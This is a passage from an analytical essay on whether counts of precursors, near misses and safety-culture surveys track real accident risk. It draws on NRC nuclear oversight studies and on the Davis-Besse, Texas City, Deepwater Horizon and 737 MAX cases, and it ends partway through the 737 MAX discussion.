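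In this kind of analysis, the NRC sets the probability of the storm itself to 1 because the storm happened. The formula requires this because the number of storms that occur already shows how frequent they are.

### Checking the sum against history

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough test of the formula. The probabilities for the 28 precursors from June 1973 to January 1979 add up to 0.91, a sum that implies about one core damage accident. One occurred, at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The probabilities for the 21 precursors from May 1979 to 2002, the date of the latest on the list, add up to 0.11, and no core damage accident followed.

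This agreement is encouraging but weak. One observed accident is compatible with any expected number from about 0.05 to 4.7. The NRC also calculated the early probabilities only after Three Mile Island, so they were not forecasts. Grading each event by how far it went tends to inflate the sum, but omitting Three Mile Island and thousands of lesser events reduces it. Two events account for 0.70 of the 0.91: the 1975 Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco that misled operators about the water in a steam generator.

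The more recent record is just as uneven. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If half of the other 72 had not happened, the count would have fallen by almost half but the risk by less than a fifth. A relief valve that failed to open at the South Texas plant in October 2024 counts as one precursor, just as the storm does. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (NRC, 2025) gives its probability as 3 in 1,000,000, so about 270 such events would equal the storm's risk.

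Although yearly precursors have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, the NRC found no significant trend in the last decade. It concluded that operators had been "effective in maintaining a flat or decreasing risk profile". The absence of a significant trend doesn't show that risk was flat or falling. If the analyst from the coin example split the 74 precursors into two five-year periods, the rate would have to rise by about 80 per cent for her to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The NRC also reports no trend in precursors of 1 in 10,000 or worse, but there were only two. It found no significant trend in precursors involving emergency generators either, although the 16 in the latest three years equal the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

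### Heinrich's pyramid and the fixed ratio

Many safety managers count small events without estimating probabilities. Their justification usually goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. On the strong reading, small and large accidents have the same causes and keep a fixed ratio, so a company that halves the number of small accidents also halves the number of large ones.

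Expected accidents equal the number of precursors multiplied by their average p. The count therefore follows the risk, as the strong reading requires, only while that average stays the same.

A hypothetical site shows how the average can change. Over many years, falls cause 600 minor injuries and one death, while chemical releases cause 30 minor injuries and nine deaths. The site's pyramid therefore has 63 minor injuries for each death. A campaign for handrails and better boots then halves the injuries and deaths from falls. Minor injuries drop by 48 per cent, from 630 to 330. The pyramid implies that deaths will drop from ten to about five, but they drop only to 9.5 because the campaign doesn't affect chemical releases.

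Something like this happened at Texas City, where the injury rate improved while escapes of material rose by half. Road accidents are a weaker example. Risk & Insurance's *Severe Collisions Decline While Distraction and Midday Risk Rise for Commercial Fleets* (2026) cites figures from Lytx, which sells driver-monitoring systems, showing that collisions among commercial fleets rose by 4 per cent in 2025 while the risk from severe collisions fell by 3 per cent. Lytx credits safety programmes and coaching, which it has a commercial interest in promoting. But drivers who keep a longer following distance may well turn some severe crashes into minor ones, and then the ratio changes because safety has improved.

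Some ratios do hold fairly steady. In API's figures for American refineries, there were 2.2 Tier 2 events for each Tier 1 event in 2011, 2.0 in 2015, 2.1 in 2020, 2.6 in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025. Chance alone could explain those differences. But a steady ratio between moderate and large leaks is much less surprising than one between cut fingers and explosions. It is also not evidence about disasters on the scale of Texas City.

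A narrower claim holds despite these objections. A small event is informative about a disaster if it lies on the same causal path, meaning that an analyst can name the further failures that would have completed the accident. After an unstable approach, those failures might be a long landing on a wet runway and late braking. When a refinery worker trips on a staircase, no plausible series of further failures leads to an explosion. The claim does not require a fixed ratio, because each kind of event can have its own p.

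### When a count is informative

A count of precursors is a good guide to risk only if analysts know the paths to the accident. An event on a path that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the sum, however close it came to causing an accident. Even known paths may be missing from a model. The fire at Browns Ferry has the highest probability on the NRC's list, 4 in 10, yet most of the agency's plant models still omit fires inside the plant. For those plants, analysts have to judge the fire risk from other studies.

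Exposure must also be stable, or the analyst must be able to correct for changes in it. Dividing by flights or reactor hours corrects for changes in the amount of activity, but not in the kind of activity. Portable equipment cut the danger of a storm like Duane Arnold's by a factor of ten, so one such storm before the plant had the equipment carried as much risk as ten afterwards. The American reactor record is useful because it covers much the same machines throughout. If owners had replaced every reactor in 2015, the clean years before then would be little guide to the safety of the new ones.

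Finally, reporting must be complete, or at least equally incomplete throughout. If pilots begin to report 60 per cent of unstable approaches instead of 30, the number of reports doubles, and the coin test will indicate a decline in safety that never happened. More data makes this worse, because a larger sample gives the analyst more confidence in the wrong conclusion. Even compulsory reporting has gaps. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one piece of equipment if another can do the same job, so NRC analysts may miss two such failures that overlap, as the agency acknowledges. Waterford had filed no event report on the tenth precursor of 2024, an emergency generator that failed during a 24-hour test.

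## Benchmarks, correlations and surveys: do the indicators track safety?

Even when there are theoretical reasons to expect a count of small events to be informative, researchers need data to show that a particular indicator is. They test it by comparing it with a second measure of safety. Serious accidents would be the natural choice, but there are too few of them, so researchers have used regulators' ratings, precursors, equipment records and overrunning maintenance work instead. The strength of a study's evidence depends largely on which measure it used and whether that measure was recorded after the indicator or over the same period.

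Several of the studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. An r of +1 means the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so at an r of 0.3 that share is 9 per cent.

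### The NRC's comparison with reactors it had already rated

Before the NRC adopted its indicators, the agency and the industry each tested them on plants with known reputations. NEI, the trade association, tested eight plants that it considered excellent, average or declining and eight from the NRC's Watch List. It had no data on how long safety systems were out of service, so it used functional failures instead. It concluded that enough of the indicators distinguished between the groups to be useful, although the evidence came mainly from functional failures and power changes.

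The NRC's staff then made their own comparison with 17 reactors. The ratings came from the senior managers' meetings that the agency's new system would replace. The agency proposed that system to the commissioners in January 1999 in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*.

| Managers' rating | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Superior | Callaway, Vogtle 1 and 2 |
| Average | Davis-Besse, Point Beach 1 and 2, Three Mile Island 1 |
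| Declining | Cooper, D.C. Cook 1 and 2, Hope Creek |
| Watch List | Crystal River, Indian Point 3, Maine Yankee, Millstone 1, 2 and 3 |

The indicators generally separated the superior reactors from the poor ones, but were less effective at distinguishing between average levels of performance. Some reactors had poor ratings because of design faults or other problems that no indicator covered, and the NRC expected its inspectors to find those problems.

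The sample is effectively smaller than 17 reactors, because they stood at 12 sites and reactors at the same site usually share managers. Two sites made up the superior group and four made up the Watch List group. An indicator that ranked those six sites at random would put the two superior ones on top one time in 15, and the staff had several indicators, which made such a chance result more likely.

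Even a larger sample would have shown only concurrent validity, meaning that the indicators matched the managers' ratings of the same plants over roughly the same years. The NRC had good reason to check this, since it wanted to replace the managers' judgement with something more objective while keeping what the managers got right. But if the managers were wrong about a plant, an indicator that agreed with them would have been wrong too.

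The ratings were also not independent of the indicators. The managers' meetings used a trending method based on indicators selected by the consultancy Arthur Andersen, and the staff checked how closely the new indicators matched Andersen's. The NRC (1998) also records that the commissioners had asked how staff would use performance trends to reach decisions at the meetings. Some of the agreement between the ratings and the new indicators therefore probably arose because indicators had already informed the ratings.

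The staff also asked whether the indicators had worsened before the managers took action on a plant, and whether they had worsened before precursor events. Either pattern would have been evidence of predictive validity. The NRC's summary of the results reports how well the indicators separated the groups but does not include an answer to either question.

By 2005 the NRC had put two of the three "average" sites, Davis-Besse and Point Beach, under its closest oversight, but neither of the superior sites. Davis-Besse came under it after the discovery of its corroded reactor lid. Both plants may have deteriorated after the managers rated them, but the result suggests that a rating of "average" was a weak standard for testing any indicator.

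### Tests of single indicators

When the NRC developed its indicator for scrams with complications, it checked the definition against two records of serious events: its list of precursors from 2003 to mid-2004, and a list of special inspections it launched after events between 2005 and mid-2006. The definition covered every event on either list that involved a scram and had enough information to judge.

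That result doesn't show on its own that the rule is selective, because a rule that called every scram complicated would also have caught them all. The number of harmless scrams the rule picks up matters too. The NRC has partial evidence on this from 1995 to 2000 plant data, which suggested that only about 5 per cent of the industry would have been rated white. The comparison may also be partly circular, because the contractor who screens event reports for precursors now uses a scram with complications as one of the criteria.

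More importantly, the NRC was classifying the same events in two ways. The NRC's 2005 *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation* suggests that a plant with a history of complicated scrams may be more likely to have a dangerous one later, but the comparison did not test that forecast.

The indicator for radioactive releases did worse. The NRC and NEI named 15 sites whose control of releases they thought poor or declining, and the NRC's staff named 12 good ones. NEI supplied data from 1995 to 1997 for 11 of the poor sites and six of the good ones. Four of the 11 poor sites had crossed into white at some point, and none of the six good ones had. So the indicator raised no false alarms but missed seven of the 11 poor sites. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. If four white results had been spread at random among the 17 sites, all four would have been at poor sites about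 14 per cent of the time.

After the indicator came into use, every plant stayed green on it from 2000 to the end of 2004. The NRC's 2010 *Gap Analysis of the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP)* reports that regional inspectors doubted whether the indicator could identify declining performance. By then, contaminated groundwater at Vermont Yankee and Indian Point had led the agency to depart from its Action Matrix and watch both plants more closely. The indicator does not count a leak into the ground against a plant until the leak reaches a measuring point and implies a large enough dose. The NRC maintained that neither case had harmed public health, so the indicator may have reflected the danger accurately while missing what worried the inspectors.

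Two other comparisons seemed to come out better. For radiation exposure of workers, the NRC found "reasonable agreement" between the indicator and the reputations of nine poor and seven good sites. For emergency drills, it collected data from 70 plants and found that those with low success rates were generally the ones it already thought were deteriorating. But the NRC had estimated drill success for those years from its own inspectors' reports, so both sides of the drill comparison relied largely on inspectors' opinions.

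Some proposed indicators fail in a way that more data would not fix. For example, the NRC considered using the results of operators' licensing examinations. Suppose two plants each have five passes for every failure, compared with 15 across the industry. One plant may train its operators badly, while the other may set much harder examinations, and only an inspector could tell which is which.

### The colours before a plant got into trouble

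In its 2005 evaluation, the NRC looked back at the plants that had ended up in Column 4 of the Action Matrix or under a special oversight panel. This review is closer to a test of prediction, because the indicators came before those outcomes.

| Plant | Results outside green beforehand | Did they contribute to the closer oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | None | No |
| Cooper | None | No |
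| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Two white at each reactor in two years | No |
| Perry | Two white in three years | No |
| Oconee 1 | One white in the year before | Yes |
| Indian Point 2 | One yellow and two white in 2000 | No |

The staff concluded that the indicators had helped less than expected in identifying poor performers early. At five of the six plants, only inspection findings or other evidence revealed the poor performance.

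The colours may still have carried some information. Since the start of the programme, 0.6 per cent of all indicator results had been outside green. A reactor with 18 indicators reports 144 results in two years, so on average fewer than one of them would be white or worse. Since a white result tends to last for several quarters, most reactors would have had none. Four of the six troubled plants had at least one, and Point Beach and Indian Point 2 had several. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that white results were more common than usual at plants heading for trouble. They were not common or serious enough to prompt the NRC to act.

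The outcome is also one of the agency's own judgements. A plant enters Column 4 because of what inspectors find, and they may examine a plant more closely if it has a white indicator.

The staff considered functional failures a leading indicator, but no plant had left the green band on it since 2000. An indicator that rates every plant the same cannot distinguish a good plant from a bad one, even if it could in the 1990s. The count was also unreliable. The plants declared about 20 per cent fewer functional failures than the Idaho National Laboratory found when it applied the definition to their event reports.

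### An attempt to test prediction at one plant

In *Predictive Validity of Leading Indicators*, Ayres, Wreathall and Merritt (2001) set out to test directly whether indicators could forecast trouble. They worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies. With staff at two nuclear plants, they listed measures that might give early warning, such as maintenance backlogs, training budgets and how often staff reported their own errors.

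One plant's records were too short to use. At the other, only about 20 of 61 candidate indicators and three of 22 possible outcomes were usable, mainly because so little had happened. The plant went four years without an event that the NRC classed as significant, and 40 months of ordinary operation without an automatic scram. The three remaining outcomes were the plant's WANO index, its running costs and the unavailability of its emergency power. None of the indicators reliably predicted the last two.

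Three backlogs stood out when compared with the WANO index. An operator work-around is an extra step operators take to compensate for an unfixed fault.

| Backlog | r with the index in the same month | r with the index later |
|---|---|---|
| Open operator work-arounds | −0.79 | +0.53 after 15 months |
| Open requests for engineering work | −0.80 | +0.53 after 14 months |
| Overdue predictive maintenance | −0.73 | +0.46 after 13 months |

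The same-month correlations are very strong and in the expected direction, but they don't show whether backlogs predict the index. The later correlations are in the wrong direction for a prediction, because a larger backlog was followed by a better index about a year later. Ayres and colleagues suggest that managers saw the backlogs and reduced them, and that the plant improved as a result. Staff confirmed that they had cut these backlogs by 80 per cent or more.

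That may be what happened, but two measures that both change steadily over the same years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. In the refinery figures, for example, the correlation between Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates is 0.96 for the five separate years given earlier, largely because both were much higher in 2011 than in any later year. The WANO index averages results over a year or two, so each month's value shares most of its data with the month before, and 40 months contain far fewer than 40 separate pieces of evidence. The researchers also calculated over 400 correlations for each outcome, by trying every lead time from 0 to 20 months for each indicator, and reported the strongest.

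When Ayres and colleagues recalculated the index from each month's figures alone, the best predictors became temporary modifications to equipment (+0.83) and the backlog of repairs (about +0.7), both within three months. Taken at face value, this means a plant with more unfinished repairs was healthier. They call the results of this part of the study contradictory.

They were much more confident about a comparison of two planned outages, which are shutdowns for refuelling and maintenance. The spring 1999 outage ran 25 per cent over schedule, and staff considered it one of the worst they had known. The autumn 2000 outage finished slightly early. In the 15 months before the bad outage, the plant had larger backlogs, spent less on training and did less preventive maintenance relative to repairs than in the 16 months before the good one. However, its WANO index was higher before the bad outage.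 The researchers called these results "unequivocal" and took them as strong evidence that leading indicators can predict what current and lagging ones cannot.

Two outages are too few to support that conclusion. The statistical tests compared months from the two periods, so they show only that the plant was run differently in each. Anything else that changed between 1998 and 2000 would have "predicted" the outages equally well. The interpretation of the figures was also flexible. The study's tables show more internal problem reports before the bad outage, but its discussion treats them as fewer and takes this as a possible sign of poor quality control. After the 1999 overrun, managers worked on making the next schedule more realistic, so the success in 2000 may partly reflect an easier target. One employee remarked that the bad outage was perhaps the best predictor of the good one. Overruns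 are also not necessarily a safety problem, although they cost money.

The study is most useful for explaining why a proper test was impossible. The plant kept changing its definitions, as a well-managed plant should when its needs change, but this left no consistent series for statistical analysis. There was also little variation to explain. The most important problem was that managers act on what they see. If a manager notices that inspections are overdue and has them done, the record will show a bad indicator followed by no accident, so an indicator that works perfectly as a warning will look useless as a predictor. Because this problem affects every study of indicators that managers can see, a weak correlation does not prove that an indicator is worthless.

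### A survey of safety culture at 63 sites

Besides counting scrams and backlogs, researchers can ask the people who work at a plant what it is like. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) did this on a much larger scale than the EPRI study. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and one for INPO, the American operators' institute, which owned the survey. In the summer of 2010 the survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. Usable answers came from 2,876 people, an average of 46 per site.

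On a seven-point scale, respondents rated 110 statements, for example that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at their station. The researchers dropped 50 statements, for instance because many people had left them unanswered or they nearly duplicated others. They averaged each site's answers to the remaining 60 and compared the averages with the site's record in 2010 and in 2011. On every measure in that record a higher number is worse, so a negative correlation means that sites with a better culture score did better. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be unlikely to be due to chance.

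| Measure | r in 2010 | r in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that people reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings tagged with any cross-cutting cause | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Findings tagged with human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Findings tagged with finding and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Unresolved patterns in those tags | −0.23 | −0.26 |
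| Column of the Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Impurities in the plant's water | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

This is the best evidence in the nuclear literature covered here that a soft measure tracks harder ones. Of the 22 correlations, 21 are in the expected direction and 13 are statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the correlations are modest. The culture score accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the next year's scrams, and the confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.02 to −0.49.

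Morrow and colleagues thought the relationships were generally stronger in the same year than in the next. This is hard to see in the overall score, whose correlations average −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. A relationship that lasts makes the survey more useful for deciding which sites to visit, but it would also be expected if some sites are consistently better run than others. The researchers did not adjust the 2011 results for each site's record in 2010, so they cannot say whether the survey adds any information beyond the previous year's scrams. The mining study by Yorio and colleagues has the same weakness.

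The same-year figures are also hard to interpret because people answered the survey between June and August 2010, after half the year's scrams had happened. Workers who had just been through several shutdowns may have thought less of their plant because of them.

The survey's nine themes are less dependable than the total. The rating of training had the strongest correlation of any theme with scrams in 2010, at −0.46, but only −0.09 in 2011. Its correlation with lost output instead strengthened, from −0.13 to −0.44. One would expect such swings when searching through nearly 200 correlations. Statements about personal responsibility were almost useless because nearly everyone agreed with them. Their average score of 6.54 out of 7 left little room for sites to differ.

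Together, the nine themes accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in the next year's concerns to the NRC and 27 per cent of the variation in water impurities. They also accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in the next year's Action Matrix column, but that is about what nine random variables fitted to 63 sites would account for by chance (9 ÷ 62). The result for concerns is the strongest in the study, though its meaning is uncertain. Morrow and colleagues think that people turn to the regulator when they lose confidence in their plant's own procedures. If so, the survey and the concerns both record what employees think of management, and the correlation shows that the two agree.

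Injuries at work were the only measure with no significant relation to the overall score in either year. This supports the lesson of Texas City only weakly, because the 2011 correlation of −0.25 narrowly missed significance, while one of −0.26 was significant. Two of the nine themes also correlated with injuries that year.

Several of the outcomes are unproven as measures of safety. The NRC's review found that patterns of tagged findings gave no early warning, so a survey that predicts these findings may not predict much else. The scram rate has a clearer link to danger, because each scram challenges the cooling systems.

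Other surveys have produced similar figures, mostly for injuries. Morrow and colleagues cite three reviews that pooled earlier studies and found average correlations with accidents or injuries between 0.22 and 0.39 in strength. Studies that followed workplaces over time gave mixed results. A five-year study found that safe behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but the general climate of opinion did not. Another, of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, found correlations in the expected direction, but they were not statistically significant and shrank in the second year. With so few installations, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been significant. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture at one American nuclear plant did not distinguish between groups of employees who should have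 differed.

### Aviation and process safety

In aviation, Verstraeten, Roelen and Speijker (2014), in *Safety performance indicators for system of organizations in aviation*, drew up indicators for a European research project on certifying new technology. They wanted each indicator to be associated with the probability of an accident, give the same reading under the same conditions and respond when conditions change. They judged that their lagging indicators met these criteria. For the leading indicators, such as how openly organisations share information, they assumed a positive relation with safety and said that it still needed validation.

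Verstraeten and colleagues proposed to do this by building the indicators into a model of how accidents happen, much as the NRC did for reactors. Such a model can show how much an indicator would matter if the model were right, but it cannot replace a comparison with what happens to real aircraft. The Amsterdam project that produced the review by Kaspers and colleagues began in 2015 to examine the validity of existing measures, so its founders evidently also regarded the question as open.

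ICAO's audit score for states looks easier to test, because the audit uses the same questions everywhere and each state also has an accident rate. But a rich state can afford more inspectors, newer aircraft and better airports, so if states with high scores had fewer accidents, the cause could be the inspectors or the aircraft. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare states of similar wealth or follow the same states as their scores changed. Comparisons of incidents between airlines also depend on how fully each airline's pilots report them.

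For refineries and chemical plants, the obvious test is whether sites with many Tier 3 events in one year have more Tier 1 events in the next. Outsiders cannot run this test with API's published totals, which leave out Tier 3. API could at least test whether Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 events, because its members report both to it every year. The gap in the published data may help explain why Swuste and colleagues found little empirical research in the field.

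### How strong a correlation could be

A correlation of −0.27 sounds feeble, but the outcome limits how strong any correlation can be. Suppose an indicator revealed each refinery's true rate of Tier 1 events exactly. It would still not predict next year's count exactly, because events happen partly by chance. Let m be the average number of events per site in a year and V the variance of the true rates between sites, which is the square of their standard deviation. If events occur at random, chance adds a variance of m to the counts, so the highest correlation that even a perfect indicator could reach is:

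highest r = √(V ÷ (V + m))

American refineries averaged 0.84 Tier 1 events each in 2025. If the standard deviation of their true rates were half the average, or 0.42, V would be 0.18 and the highest possible r would be 0.42. An indicator that achieved 0.3 would then be doing quite well. (The spread is an assumption.)

The limit falls steeply as the outcome becomes rarer. For a disaster that happens at the average site once in 1,000 years, with the same relative spread, a perfect indicator would reach an r of only 0.016. A researcher would need roughly 31,000 site-years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation, and those site-years would include about 31 disasters. The 92 refineries would take more than three centuries to produce that much data.

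None of the studies described here uses a catastrophe as its outcome. The closest substitutes are the NRC's precursors and the mining study's fatal accidents, some of which killed only one person. The table shows what each study compared. "Expected" means that worse indicators went with worse outcomes.

| Study | Outcome used | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 17 reactors | Managers' ratings, same period | Expected | Separated the extremes but not the middle |
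| NRC, complicated scrams | Precursors and special inspections, same events | Expected | Caught all with enough information; about 5% of the industry would be white |
| NRC, radioactive releases | Sites' reputations, same period | Expected | Flagged 4 of 11 poor sites and 0 of 6 good ones |
| NRC, colours in use | Later move to the closest oversight | Expected, weakly | Four of six plants had a result outside green; it contributed to the move at one |
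| Ayres and colleagues, backlogs | WANO index at one plant | Expected in the same month, reversed a year later | r up to −0.80, then about +0.5 |
| Ayres and colleagues, outages | Overrun or early finish | Expected for backlogs, reversed for the WANO index | Two outages |
| Morrow and colleagues, same year | Eleven measures at 63 sites | Expected for ten | r from 0.01 to −0.39 |
| Morrow and colleagues, next year | The same eleven measures | Expected for all | r from −0.12 to −0.45 |
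| Yorio and colleagues, near misses | Fatal accidents at mines, next year | Expected | About 3% higher odds for each near miss |

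## Accidents that the indicators missed or caught

Much of the argument about safety indicators rests on investigations of single accidents, because no correlation study has been able to use disasters as its outcome. An investigation can show what people were measuring beforehand and what they overlooked. It is much weaker evidence of how often indicators fail, because investigators study only cases where something has gone badly wrong.

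### Davis-Besse: two years of green

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was six inches of carbon steel, with 69 tubes, called nozzles, passing through it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel down to a thin stainless lining. FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the operator's own analysis, puts the remaining thickness at about 0.3 inches on average. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

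GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative agency of the US Congress, states that the plant received only green ratings from April 2000, when the Reactor Oversight Process began, until the corrosion was discovered. The corrosion had been under way for at least four years by then. The NRC issued a red finding only afterwards, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

Plant staff and inspectors had seen several signs of a leak:

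- After a repair in 1999, between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons of coolant a minute were escaping from an unknown source. Before mid-1998 the figure had been 0.06 or less.
- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building, but cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. From 1998 to 2002, boric acid clogged the monitors and put them out of action hundreds of times.
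- The filters also collected iron oxide, which forms when carbon steel corrodes. NRC inspectors noted this in 1999 and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".
- During refuelling in 2000, a FirstEnergy official says he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

No indicator covered any of these signs. The NRC's leakage indicator measures only coolant that escapes from known sources, so it excluded the leakage from unknown sources at Davis-Besse. That leakage had a separate legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, but the highest rate after the repair was a quarter of that. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

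Comparing the plant with its own past, as ICAO recommends to airlines, might have worked better, since leakage had at least doubled and perhaps quadrupled. The trend would still have been hard to interpret. Operators estimate leakage by comparing the coolant they expect with the coolant they find, and GAO notes that the result can swing between positive and negative from day to day. A leaking relief valve had also raised the figure to 0.8 gallons in 1998. When FirstEnergy repaired the valve, the NRC judged the problem solved, although leakage never returned to its old level.

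The new oversight process also made the signs less visible by limiting inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance. Reports after April 2000 therefore no longer mentioned the leakage, acid and rust that earlier ones had described. In 2000 the NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion, because inspectors had rarely had time to use it.

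Davis-Besse's good reputation reduced the scrutiny further. The regional office was busy with plants that had known problems, and it left the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse vacant for long periods. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), describes a loop in which fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which then seemed to justify fewer inspections. This matters because the whole process is designed to rely on inspectors to find what the indicators cannot.

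A warning from another plant led to the discovery. In 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling. The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to a date in mid-February 2002, although its own estimate of core damage frequency, 5.4 in 100,000 a year, was above the level it generally accepted. Chance also played a part. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes how a nozzle tipped over during repair, which led workers to clear away the acid around it and find the hole.

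The NRC later estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. Its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, more than seven times the figure for the Duane Arnold storm. That total includes the risk from design problems in emergency pumps and in the system that recirculates water after a leak, so the green indicators had missed these problems as well as the hole. A pump can pass its routine tests and count as available even if a design fault would disable it in a real accident.

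### Why GAO wanted measures of safety culture

The signs at Davis-Besse had reached people who could have acted on them, so GAO looked at how those people made decisions. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have let staff see the whole lid, mainly because of its cost. Staff had to look through five-by-seven-inch openings instead. The 2000 restart schedule left them too little time to remove all the acid. Managers treated cleaning the air coolers as routine and did not trace the acid's source.

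None of the NRC's indicators recorded choices like these. GAO recommended that the NRC monitor patterns in how operators behave and organise their work, as an early warning of decline. The NRC objected that such judgements were subjective and that assessing a company's organisation came close to managing it. But it added safety culture to its inspections and assessments in July 2006.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reports that between 2001 and 2005 the plants with poorer results tended to have weaknesses in human performance and in finding and fixing problems. Inspectors supplied much of the evidence for both the results and the weaknesses, so the link shows concurrent validity at best. The NRC's 2014 review found no early warning in such patterns, which counts against GAO's hope that they would provide it. The surveys of safety culture found only modest correlations.

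Davis-Besse is also weaker evidence for measuring culture than GAO suggested, because several of the missed signs were physical and easy to count, such as the number of air-cooler cleanings. The inspectors didn't know that frequent cleaning might mean the lid was corroding.

The NRC made more direct changes too. It required thorough examinations of reactor lids, trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, and told them to look for problems that had recurred over five years. It also planned criteria for judging how operators respond to rising leakage.

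At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2006), the subcommittee's chairman called the plant's green ratings "entirely wrong". He was right if the ratings are read as a judgement of the plant, but the leakage indicator probably gave the correct colour under its rule. The mistake was to treat that colour as evidence that the lid was sound.

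### Texas City: the number BP already had

BP's injury rate at Texas City was falling while the number of releases it recorded there rose by half. The Baker panel concluded that relying on injury rates had hindered BP's understanding of process risk at its American refineries.

The explosion in March 2005 followed the start-up of a tower that separates hydrocarbons. Operators overfilled the tower, its level instrument gave a false reading and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid poured into an old vent stack that opened to the air, and a vapour cloud formed near trailers full of contractors. CSB investigators found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had also involved abnormally high liquid levels or pressures. The refinery had not investigated these start-ups as near misses, though many would count as Tier 3 events today.

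The refinery's manager had commissioned a workforce survey about its culture, and in January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported that many workers feared a fatal accident. This supports using such surveys, though one case cannot show how often workers at refineries that never explode have the same fear. It also shows the limits of measurement, since the refinery kept operating much as before after receiving the result.

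BP later stopped using this type of vent stack, and the industry changed its guidance on where to place trailers. The CSB's recommendation for common indicators led to API RP 754.

### Deepwater Horizon: seven years without a lost-time injury

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to congratulate the crew, partly for going seven years without an injury that caused someone to miss work. That evening, oil and gas burst from the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

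The injury record was probably accurate, and it reflected real care over falls, lifting and protective equipment, but it contained almost no information about whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. To test the cement, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for it to rise again, which would mean fluid was leaking in. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, but the crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation and declared the test a success. In the last 50 minutes before the explosion, the rig's instruments also recorded pressure changes that should have alerted the crew.

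The Deepwater Horizon blowout had precursors. In March 2010, fluid entered the same well for about half an hour before the crew noticed. In December 2009, another Transocean crew nearly lost control of a North Sea well after a successful pressure test. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that its lessons had apparently not reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Counting such influxes, and recording how long each crew took to notice them, would have measured the danger far better than the injury rate did. Influxes at a single well are rare, so the count would have had to cover many rigs.

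The injury rate was almost as uninformative after the disaster. Transocean described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its incident rate and a measure of potential severity, even though it lost a rig and 11 people died that year. An indicator that can improve in such a year does not measure the risk of losing a rig.

After the blowout, the US government required offshore operators to adopt formal safety management. It also broke up the agency that had been responsible for both safety and collecting drilling revenue.

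### The 737 MAX: a hazard with no history

In 2017 nobody died in a passenger jet crash anywhere in the world. That year the Boeing 737 MAX entered service with new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without any pilot action. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, and its pilot manuals did not explain the system. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

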